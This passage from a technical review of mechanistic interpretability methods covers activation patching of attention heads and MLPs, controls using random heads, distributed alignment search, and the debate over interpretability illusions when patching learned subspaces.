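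Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's large attention total reflects its large number of heads. But the average effect per component also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the model. If effects add, patching all eight heads of a Gemma layer together would have an average effect of 2.16, about four times the average for an MLP. Dividing each MLP into its neurons would make the average effect of an MLP unit look negligible.

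If the effects are additive, the sum would be the same under either division, so attention's 80% would not be an artefact of counting. It would be an artefact if heads in the same layer interact, or if the sum ignores signs, so that opposing effects add instead of cancelling. Patching all the heads of a layer together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects would test this.

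The strongest heads account for only a small part of the attention total. In Gemma, heads 0 and 1 of layer 17 have effects of 6.5 and 3.7, which together make up 14% of the total of 73.3, although an earlier version of the paper stated that they matter more than all other heads combined. The five strongest heads account for 22% of the attention total in Gemma and 6% in Qwen. The rest comes from hundreds of heads with small effects.

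### Different units point to different layers

Gemma's strongest head is in layer 17, halfway through the model, but the final third of the layers accounts for 45% of the summed effects, compared with 37% for the middle third and 17% for the first. Many weaker components in late layers together outweigh the few strong heads in the middle.

Wu and colleagues also patched the whole attention or MLP output of one layer, using 16 pairs of requests with equal numbers of tokens. This time they measured how much of the logit difference between the two tools the patch transferred. At the last token of the prompt, replacing Gemma's attention output transferred only 0.11 in layer 17, which has the strongest heads, but 0.44 in layer 23.

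Other heads in layer 17 may partly cancel the two strong ones. The change of measure is another possible reason, because the single-head experiment used the score of one tool, which, unlike a logit difference, also reflects shifts common to all tools. Patching heads 0 and 1 again and measuring the logit difference would help separate these explanations.

Replacing the whole residual state at the last token transferred 31% of the logit difference at layer 16, 76% at layer 20, 87% at layer 23 and 100% at layer 33, the last layer. The last figure had to be 100% because the logits are computed from that state alone. The peak is therefore at layer 17 for single heads, layer 23 among the reported attention outputs and layer 33 for residual states.

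In both models, replacing the last layer's MLP output at the last token gave −0.24, so the patch moved the answer away from the second tool. This MLP usually lowers the score of the tool the model is about to name, so its output from the second request lowers the second tool's score even when copied into a run where that tool already has the lower score. Ranking components by absolute effect size would list this MLP as important without showing that its effect is negative.

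In Qwen, replacing either the attention output or the MLP output of layer 0 at the tokens where the requests differ gave 0.99. Wu and colleagues treat both figures as upper bounds, because a patch this early nearly replaces the representation of the request itself. But in Gemma, the same test gave 0.34 for the MLP output and 0.01 for the attention output.

### Restoring a head together with its input state

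A single head can also look irrelevant because the state around it is still corrupted. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues encountered this while studying how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the largest of several numbers (*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026).

In the version with two numbers, the clean prompt might ask for the maximum of 60 and 10, and the corrupted prompt for the maximum of 3 and 10. When a patch succeeds, the model answers 3 rather than 60, so the patched activations carry the position of the larger number, not its value. Hindupur and colleagues therefore measured how far a patch shifts the logits from 10 towards 3.

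With three numbers, the clean prompt might contain 90, 60 and 30, and the corrupted prompt 10, 60 and 30. They looked for heads in layer 14 that bring information about the first number to the position of the second, which is the largest number in the corrupted prompt. Restoring one head's output there had almost no effect, so they used a joint patch:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and restore the whole residual state after layer 13 at the position of 60.
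2. In the same run, restore the output of one layer-14 head at that position, and let everything else recompute.
3. Repeat the run with only the state restored, as a baseline.
4. Compare the two results.

The head's contribution is the effect of the joint patch minus the baseline. This difference equals the head's separate effect plus its interaction with the state. The separate effect is close to zero here, so almost all of the contribution is interaction.

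Without the baseline, every head in the layer would appear to matter, because the restored state has an effect of its own. Suppose the state alone recovers 0.30. Patching an irrelevant head along with it would also recover 0.30, while patching a useful head along with it might recover 0.70.

The token 60 is the same in both runs, so the state at its position differs only because earlier layers have brought in some information about the first number. Restoring that state removes traces of the corrupted 10 that would otherwise conflict with the head's clean output.

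The joint patch can still miss some heads. If a head reads only from its own position, restoring the state there is enough to restore the head's clean output, so also patching the head adds nothing to the baseline. The method therefore mainly finds heads that bring in information from positions that are still corrupted.

For two numbers, Hindupur and colleagues also give results for each part alone. They restored only one direction of the output of head 14 in layer 14, which copies the first number, and one direction of the layer-13 state, which represents the second. The table gives the share of prompts for which the model then named the predicted number:

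| Restored at the second number | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the head's output | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| Direction in the layer-13 state | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| Both | 0.675 | 0.885 |

Here the head has an effect on its own, so a joint patch is not always needed. When the first number changes, restoring the state direction has no effect alone but adds 0.215 when combined with the head. The measure counts only whether the answer changes, so a logit shift too small to change the answer alone can still change it when added to a larger shift. The extra 0.215 could therefore arise without any interaction inside the model.

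At the last token of the three-number prompts, restoring the residual state recovered 0.09 after layer 19 and 0.55 after layer 20. Hindupur and colleagues then patched each of layer 20's heads separately, without restoring the residual state before the layer, and compared each patch with one of the layer's whole attention output. They attribute the increase to a single head, which attends to the position of the largest number.

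The whole-attention patch measures the total effect to explain, and the state baseline in layer 14 is the amount to subtract. If patching one head has the same effect as patching the whole attention output, the other 27 heads add no net effect, although some may have effects that cancel. If every head has a smaller effect than the whole output, the effect is spread over several heads or depends on their combination.

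### Two controls for a set of heads

A large effect from patching a set of heads does not show that the experimenter chose the right ones. Any set of that size might have worked, or the set might just carry the answer from one prompt to the other. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* used a separate control for each possibility.

The task is to continue patterns of arbitrary words. Under the rule ABA the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The study copied the outputs of selected heads from a donor prompt with ten examples into a prompt with only two words and no examples. In Gemma 2-2B it patched 16 of the 208 heads: seven induction heads, which apply the rule, and nine retrieval heads, which fetch the word to output.

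The figures are the percentages of prompts that the model completed according to the donor's rule:

| Model and rule | No patch | Induction heads | Induction heads, donor with other words | Retrieval heads | Both sets | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, ABA | 1.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABB | 7.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 72.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABA | 2.5 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 5.0 |
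| Llama 3.1-8B, ABB | 1.0 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 84.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABA | 0.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABB | 2.5 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 60.0 | 85.0 | 3.5 |

The donor with other words follows the same rule as the patched prompt but shares no words with it. If the induction heads carried only the answer word, this donor would supply the wrong word and the gain would disappear. Llama kept the whole gain, so its heads carry the rule. Gemma kept 73% of the gain for ABA and Qwen kept about half for ABB, which suggests that their heads also carry some information about the particular words.

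This control covered only the induction heads. The main donor ends with the same two words as the patched prompt, so the retrieval heads could still insert the answer word directly. The study's argument against this is that the retrieval heads alone reached only 17.5% in Gemma on ABA, compared with 56% for both sets. The argument is weaker for Qwen on ABB, where the retrieval heads alone reached 60%.

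The random control patched 16 heads from outside the circuit instead of the chosen heads, at the same positions, to test whether copying any 16 heads from a prompt with examples would help. When the patched prompt had no examples, patching the random heads changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points, compared with gains of 44 to 84 points for both sets.

Patching random heads had a larger effect when the prompt contained one example. It lowered Gemma's accuracy on ABB from 57% to 47% and raised Llama's on ABA from 59.5% to 66.5%. A comparison with the unpatched model would therefore slightly understate the circuit's advantage for Gemma and overstate it for Llama.

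### What matching the number of heads leaves open

A random sample with the same number of heads may still draw them from different layers. Gemma's leading induction and retrieval heads are all in layers 12 to 25, while nearly half of a random sample would come from earlier layers. The random heads might therefore fail because of their depth rather than because they are outside the circuit.

*Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which steps matter in a model's written reasoning, avoided this problem when it disabled a group of heads concentrated in late layers. For each head in the group, its control disabled another head from the same layer. This isn't always possible without overlap between the two sets, because the group included more than half of the heads in some late layers.

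The choice of random control can make a large difference. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled large groups of heads connected with copying repeated text and measured how much of that ability the model lost. In GPT-Neo, disabling random groups of the same size removed 63.5% of the ability, while disabling random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removed 97.1%. A group might therefore seem unusually important compared with the first control but not with the second.

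A single random draw of control heads is also unreliable. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) redirected the attention of sets of 100 heads towards one part of an image. This raises the same problem of choosing a control set, although it is not activation patching. They measured how much the redirection changed the probability of the right answer, and random sets matched by layer scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Depending on the draw, the same chosen heads could look useless or highly effective. None of the 12 chosen sets clearly outperformed its random sets. The study of word patterns reports only one accuracy per condition for its random heads, with no range over draws, but the control stayed close to the unpatched result in all six conditions without examples.

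Even when removing a set of heads harms a task more than removing many random sets does, those heads may not be specific to the task. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, chose the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most harmed the copying of word sequences. On new examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five and 0.051 for 1,000 sets matched by layer, and no random set reached 0.412. But removing the same heads also harmed arithmetic. The difference between the two tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). These figures average the effects of removing heads one at a time, so they don't measure what the five heads do together.

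## Patching a subspace instead of the whole state

Comparing against random heads is a useful control when an experimenter picks a set of heads from a few hundred candidates. A single state has infinitely many directions, and experimenters usually find one by training it to change the output. Patching along such a direction can have a large effect even where patching the whole state has none.

### Learning which direction to patch

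In this work neither prompt has to be corrupted, so researchers speak of a base run, which receives the patch, and a source run, which supplies it. For a single direction $d$ of length 1, the earlier formula for a subspace patch becomes

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + dd^{\top}\left(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The product $d^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$ is the distance between the two states along $d$, and the patch moves the base state along $d$ by that distance. The part of the base state orthogonal to $d$ doesn't change. The patched vector therefore mixes two states, whereas whole-state patching inserts a vector that the model computed itself.

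*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction in four steps:

1. Choose a variable that the model might use, such as which of two names comes first, and a place to look for it.
2. For each pair of prompts, work out what the model should answer if only that variable took its value from the source prompt.
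3. Patch along a trial direction, compare the model's answer with the desired one, and adjust the direction by gradient descent. The model's weights stay fixed.
4. On new pairs, count how often the patched model gives the desired answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The method found perfect matches for two variables, one for equality and one for entailment between words. The entailment representation turned out to consist of representations of the individual words. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to patch.

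The training signal depends only on the final answer, so DAS rewards any direction that produces that answer, by whatever route.

### A three-neuron network with a second route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrated the risk in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden neurons:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

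Neuron 3 carries the signal. Neuron 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. Neuron 2 is dormant, which means it is always 0 but changing it would change the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between neurons 1 and 2, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, although neuron 3 has not changed. The difference in neuron 1 between the two inputs determines the size of the patch, and the patch affects the output through neuron 2.

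Patching neurons 1 and 2 completely gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so it has no effect, even though patching one direction within them has the full effect. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the one-direction patch works through a route that the network does not normally use.

### One direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small

They then looked for the same pattern in indirect object identification, where the output of S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 makes the name mover heads in later layers attend less to the repeated name. The MLP of layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

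The base and source prompts differed only in whether Mary or John came first. John gives the book in both, so "Mary" is the right answer in both. If a patch transfers only the position signal, the name movers look for Mary where John now stands, and the model should answer "John". Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual state after layer 8. They tested both on new names and sentence templates. A fall of 100% in the logit difference puts the two names level:

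| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in "Mary", but patching one learned direction in its hidden activations removed 46.7% of the logit difference. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons and only 768 outputs, so its output matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes to the hidden activations within that space cannot affect anything downstream. When Makelov and colleagues removed the null-space part of the learned direction, the effect dropped to 13.5%. The effect of patching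 the residual direction hardly depended on a null-space part.

As mentioned earlier in connection with ROME, they expect most MLPs between two communicating components to contain such directions. They expect this because the hidden neurons receive the signal along with everything else in the residual state, and some combination of those neurons can write to the direction that the later component reads. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they used DAS and found an even stronger direction.

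They also discuss another possible reading, in which the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. They consider this less likely, partly because of the result with random weights and partly because nearly every MLP between two such components would then have to contain a cancelling pair. They recommend searching in residual states, which contain everything that earlier layers have added at a position, and checking how a patch achieves its effect.

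### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to both the definition and the evidence.

Their main argument concerns the test that removes a direction's null-space part. Inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction may have a null-space part. They apply the test to neuron 3, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct. Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Neuron 3 would therefore count as an illusion, because it keeps only 20% of its effect.

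This calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the remaining direction is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it gives the full output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes the drop here, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the drop larger.

Their broader conclusion still holds for this network. Removing the null-space part of the illusory direction leaves the same line as it does for neuron 3, so the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than neuron 3 does. The test cannot distinguish the two directions because the network has a single output, which responds to only one line in the hidden layer. The test is more informative with 768 outputs, as in GPT-2 small.

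Wu and colleagues also point out that the toy network has more than one valid description. In rotated coordinates, it computes $x - x + x$, and the supposedly illusory direction carries the first $x$. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. They argue that real models differ because heads and MLPs perform different functions, so a rotation that mixes them would give a worse explanation.

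The second objection is that patching along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that solves 91.6% of the prompts. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failed search rather than a misleading success. They add that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the model's behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

That example starts with the two answers almost equally likely. GPT-2 small, by contrast, starts with a logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in that difference would leave odds of about 6 to 1. Accuracy also misses components that are known to matter. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each layer-8 head separately, none of the directions changed the answers, including those in the two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10. Together, those two heads reached less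 than 20% accuracy, and the layer's whole attention output reached about 48%. An experimenter who required high accuracy from each unit would dismiss both S-inhibition heads along with the MLP.

The reply makes a stronger case against a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. There, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to insert one answer, and there is no evidence that it would work for other facts.

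Both sides agree on most of the findings. Wu and colleagues reproduced the two main results, with an accuracy of 70% in the residual state after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. They also expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common. The two sides disagree about what to call a direction that works even though its component normally contributes nothing. Makelov and colleagues call it an illusion, while Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure.

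### When a part exceeds the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz instead asked when patching part of a state changes the output more than patching all of it.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let $w$ be the gradient of the answer's log odds, which gives the rate at which they change as the state moves in each direction. To first order, treating the rest of the model as linear, the effect of patching along $d$ is

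$$e(d) = (w^{\top}d)(d^{\top}\Delta)$$

The first factor is how strongly the answer responds, and the second is how far the patch moves the state. The effects of patching each direction in a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w^{\top}\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one part therefore has a larger effect than patching the whole state exactly when the effects of the remaining parts add up to a negative number.

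Take a state with two coordinates, a gradient of (1, 1) and a state difference of (2, −1):

| Patched | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Second coordinate | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Whole state | (2, −1) | 1 |

Patching the first coordinate has twice the effect of patching everything, because it leaves out a change that pushes the answer back. The largest possible effect of a single direction is

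$$\frac{1}{2}\left(w^{\top}\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right)$$

or 2.08 in this example. The best direction lies halfway between the gradient and the state difference, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −1.08.

This additivity holds for parts of one state, which the later layers take as input together, but not for successive layers, as the earlier example with two linear layers showed.

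Patching a subspace can have a larger effect than patching the whole state even when the subspace leaves out no opposing feature. In an example by Tanyel and Ayvaz, the state difference is (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1), so patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction with the largest effect gives 1.207, because it also shifts the second coordinate by 0.354, even though that coordinate is the same for both inputs. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the best direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the pattern of the illusion, in which the inputs differ along a disconnected direction and the output responds to the resulting shift along a dormant one.

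For a single pair of prompts, the two explanations are equivalent, because rotating the axes turns an example of one into an example of the other. Testing whether a second feature opposes the first requires pairs in which the two features vary separately.

If all pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle $\theta$ between that direction and the average state difference:

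$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At 0°, patching a single direction cannot have a larger effect than patching the whole state. The ratio is 1.5 at 60° and 3.3 at 79.7°, the median angle measured on tasks with two possible answers.

### Fourteen models at the last state

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested the last layer's state at the last position, where whole-state patching must give exactly the total effect. They used 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and kept 1,168 combinations of model and task with enough data and a clear total effect. In each, they trained one direction from the same starting points with different objectives:

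| Training objective | Typical effect, as a multiple of the total effect |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability of the source answer | 1.64 to 3.00 |
| Match the source run's probabilities for all next tokens | 0.91 to 1.06 |
| Squared distance from the total effect | Within about 3% of 1 |

The ranges are medians for each model. With cross-entropy, the usual objective, the learned direction's effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. Cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the effect grows, until the answer is almost certain, so training increases the effect beyond what the source prompt produces.

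The last row is less surprising than the first because its objective specifies the total effect as the target. Many directions can have the same effect, so matching the total does not show that the direction corresponds to the variable the model uses. The middle row is more informative because its objective does not specify the total effect, yet the resulting direction's effect is still close to it.

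An opposing feature could have produced the excess in some tasks. For example, the benchmark's subject-verb agreement pairs changed the noun as well as its number, as in "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number. The learned directions still had 1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 times on the original pairs.

The excess persisted with larger subspaces. In indirect object identification with twenty names, patching a single direction did not exceed the total effect in any model, but patching a learned subspace of 16 or more dimensions always did. To first order, the largest possible effect rises while there are still directions to add that increase the effect, then falls once only opposing directions remain, returning to the total effect when the subspace covers the whole state.

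At this location, the linear approximation predicted the effect of whole-state patching with a median error of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. This range excludes Gemma-2-9B, which limits its final logits with a nonlinear function. On two-answer tasks, the angle measured before training predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%.

### Sites where the whole state does little

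Tanyel and Ayvaz patched one part of the sentence at one layer inside the network, in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 times the total effect.

They also compared each direction with a more demanding reference. For every site, they patched the whole state both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and used the larger of the site's two contributions. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had a significant positive effect but this reference did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total.

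Much of the excess passes through attention. A patch can make an earlier token match a later head's query more closely, so that the head attends to it more. The change in the attention score follows the same formula as the change in the answer, with the gradient of the score in place of $w$. Suppose a head gives a token 1% of its attention and the real state difference leaves the score unchanged. If the product of the lengths of the gradient and the state difference is 10, patching along the best direction raises the score by 5 and the attention to about 60%.

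Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this route by holding all later attention weights at their base values. This removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching.

Changing the objective had a similar result inside the network, provided that its target suited the site. A squared error with the total effect as its target still produced an excess, because most sites account for only part of the total. When the target was instead the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, the learned effect was close to that value.

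However, patching along a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state even if the direction wasn't trained. Outside indirect object identification, patching along the average state difference gave 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the untrained direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times.

### Published scores and a proposed check

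These results change how we should interpret benchmarks that give higher scores to larger effects. CausalGym ranks seven methods for finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks, with whole-state patching as one of its baselines. The published DAS scores were typically 2.1 to 3.1 times that baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source prompts, which affects 19 tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat the baseline in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods beat it in 76 of 600.

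When the results were reproduced in six models, whole-state patching did about as well at the sites DAS favoured as at its own best sites. DAS therefore led because it scored higher than whole-state patching at the same sites, not because it found better ones.

In a second published result, Tigges and colleagues patched a sentiment direction at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4b and got a score of 109.8%. Patching the whole layer must give 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the experiment and got 114.7%, but the 95% interval, from 85.0% to 137.4%, includes 100%, so it is unclear whether patching this direction has a larger effect than patching the whole layer.

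Benchmarks that count right answers can fail to show when DAS exceeds the total effect. In 317 of the 1,103 combinations where it did so at the last state, both DAS and whole-state patching got every test pair right.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone or with one other part of the sentence.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, and attribute any excess to the choice of direction.
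3. If only the learned direction has an effect, do not treat that effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. They demonstrate the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B with the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", where the source prompt reverses the sentiment. All effects are multiples of the total effect:

| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention fixed |
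|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | 0.01 |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

A map based only on learned directions would rank "cherished" at layer 10 above "sweet" at layer 8 in importance, but whole-state patching gives the opposite order.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether a direction matches the model's own variable. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the check would not flag it. In indirect object identification, the check would flag the MLP direction, but it would also flag the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated, because that direction's effect (140.7%) exceeds the whole state's (123.6%).

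The model may use a site even when patching its whole state has a weak effect, because the site may matter only in combination with others. Patching one other part of the sentence at the same time catches some of these cases, but Tanyel and Ayvaz note that this misses effects that need three or more parts.

### States that the model does not normally produce

A subspace patch combines parts of two states, so the result may be unlike any state the model computes from a real prompt. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example in which all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. They prove that patching coordinates can produce a state outside any convex set of natural states, unless the set is a box aligned with the axes.

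They also measured this in language models for three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes states with a few active features), and DAS. In all three, the altered states were further from natural states than two samples of natural states were from each other.

Grant and colleagues don't consider every such departure harmful. A patch that moves the state only in directions that later computations don't use cannot affect a claim about the output. A departure is harmful when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their small networks, adding the average difference between classes A and B to states from class B changes every prediction to A. For one of the two B states, however, the change comes entirely from a neuron that is never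 active for natural members of class A.

Another of their examples shows how such a patch can look like confirmation. The output is

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

In natural states $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel and the output depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only $h_2$ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, the same as patching the whole state. Patching each coordinate separately changes the output by 2, −2, −1 and −1, which add up to the whole effect of −2. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

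One study added a penalty to DAS training to keep patched states closer to natural ones. The penalty is the distance between the patched state and an average of natural states that have the intended values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions trained with only a version of the penalty also worked better on classes held out of training.

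Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure does not rule out a hidden pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that a subspace patch never moves a state further than a whole-state patch does, so it can activate such a pathway without an unusually large change.
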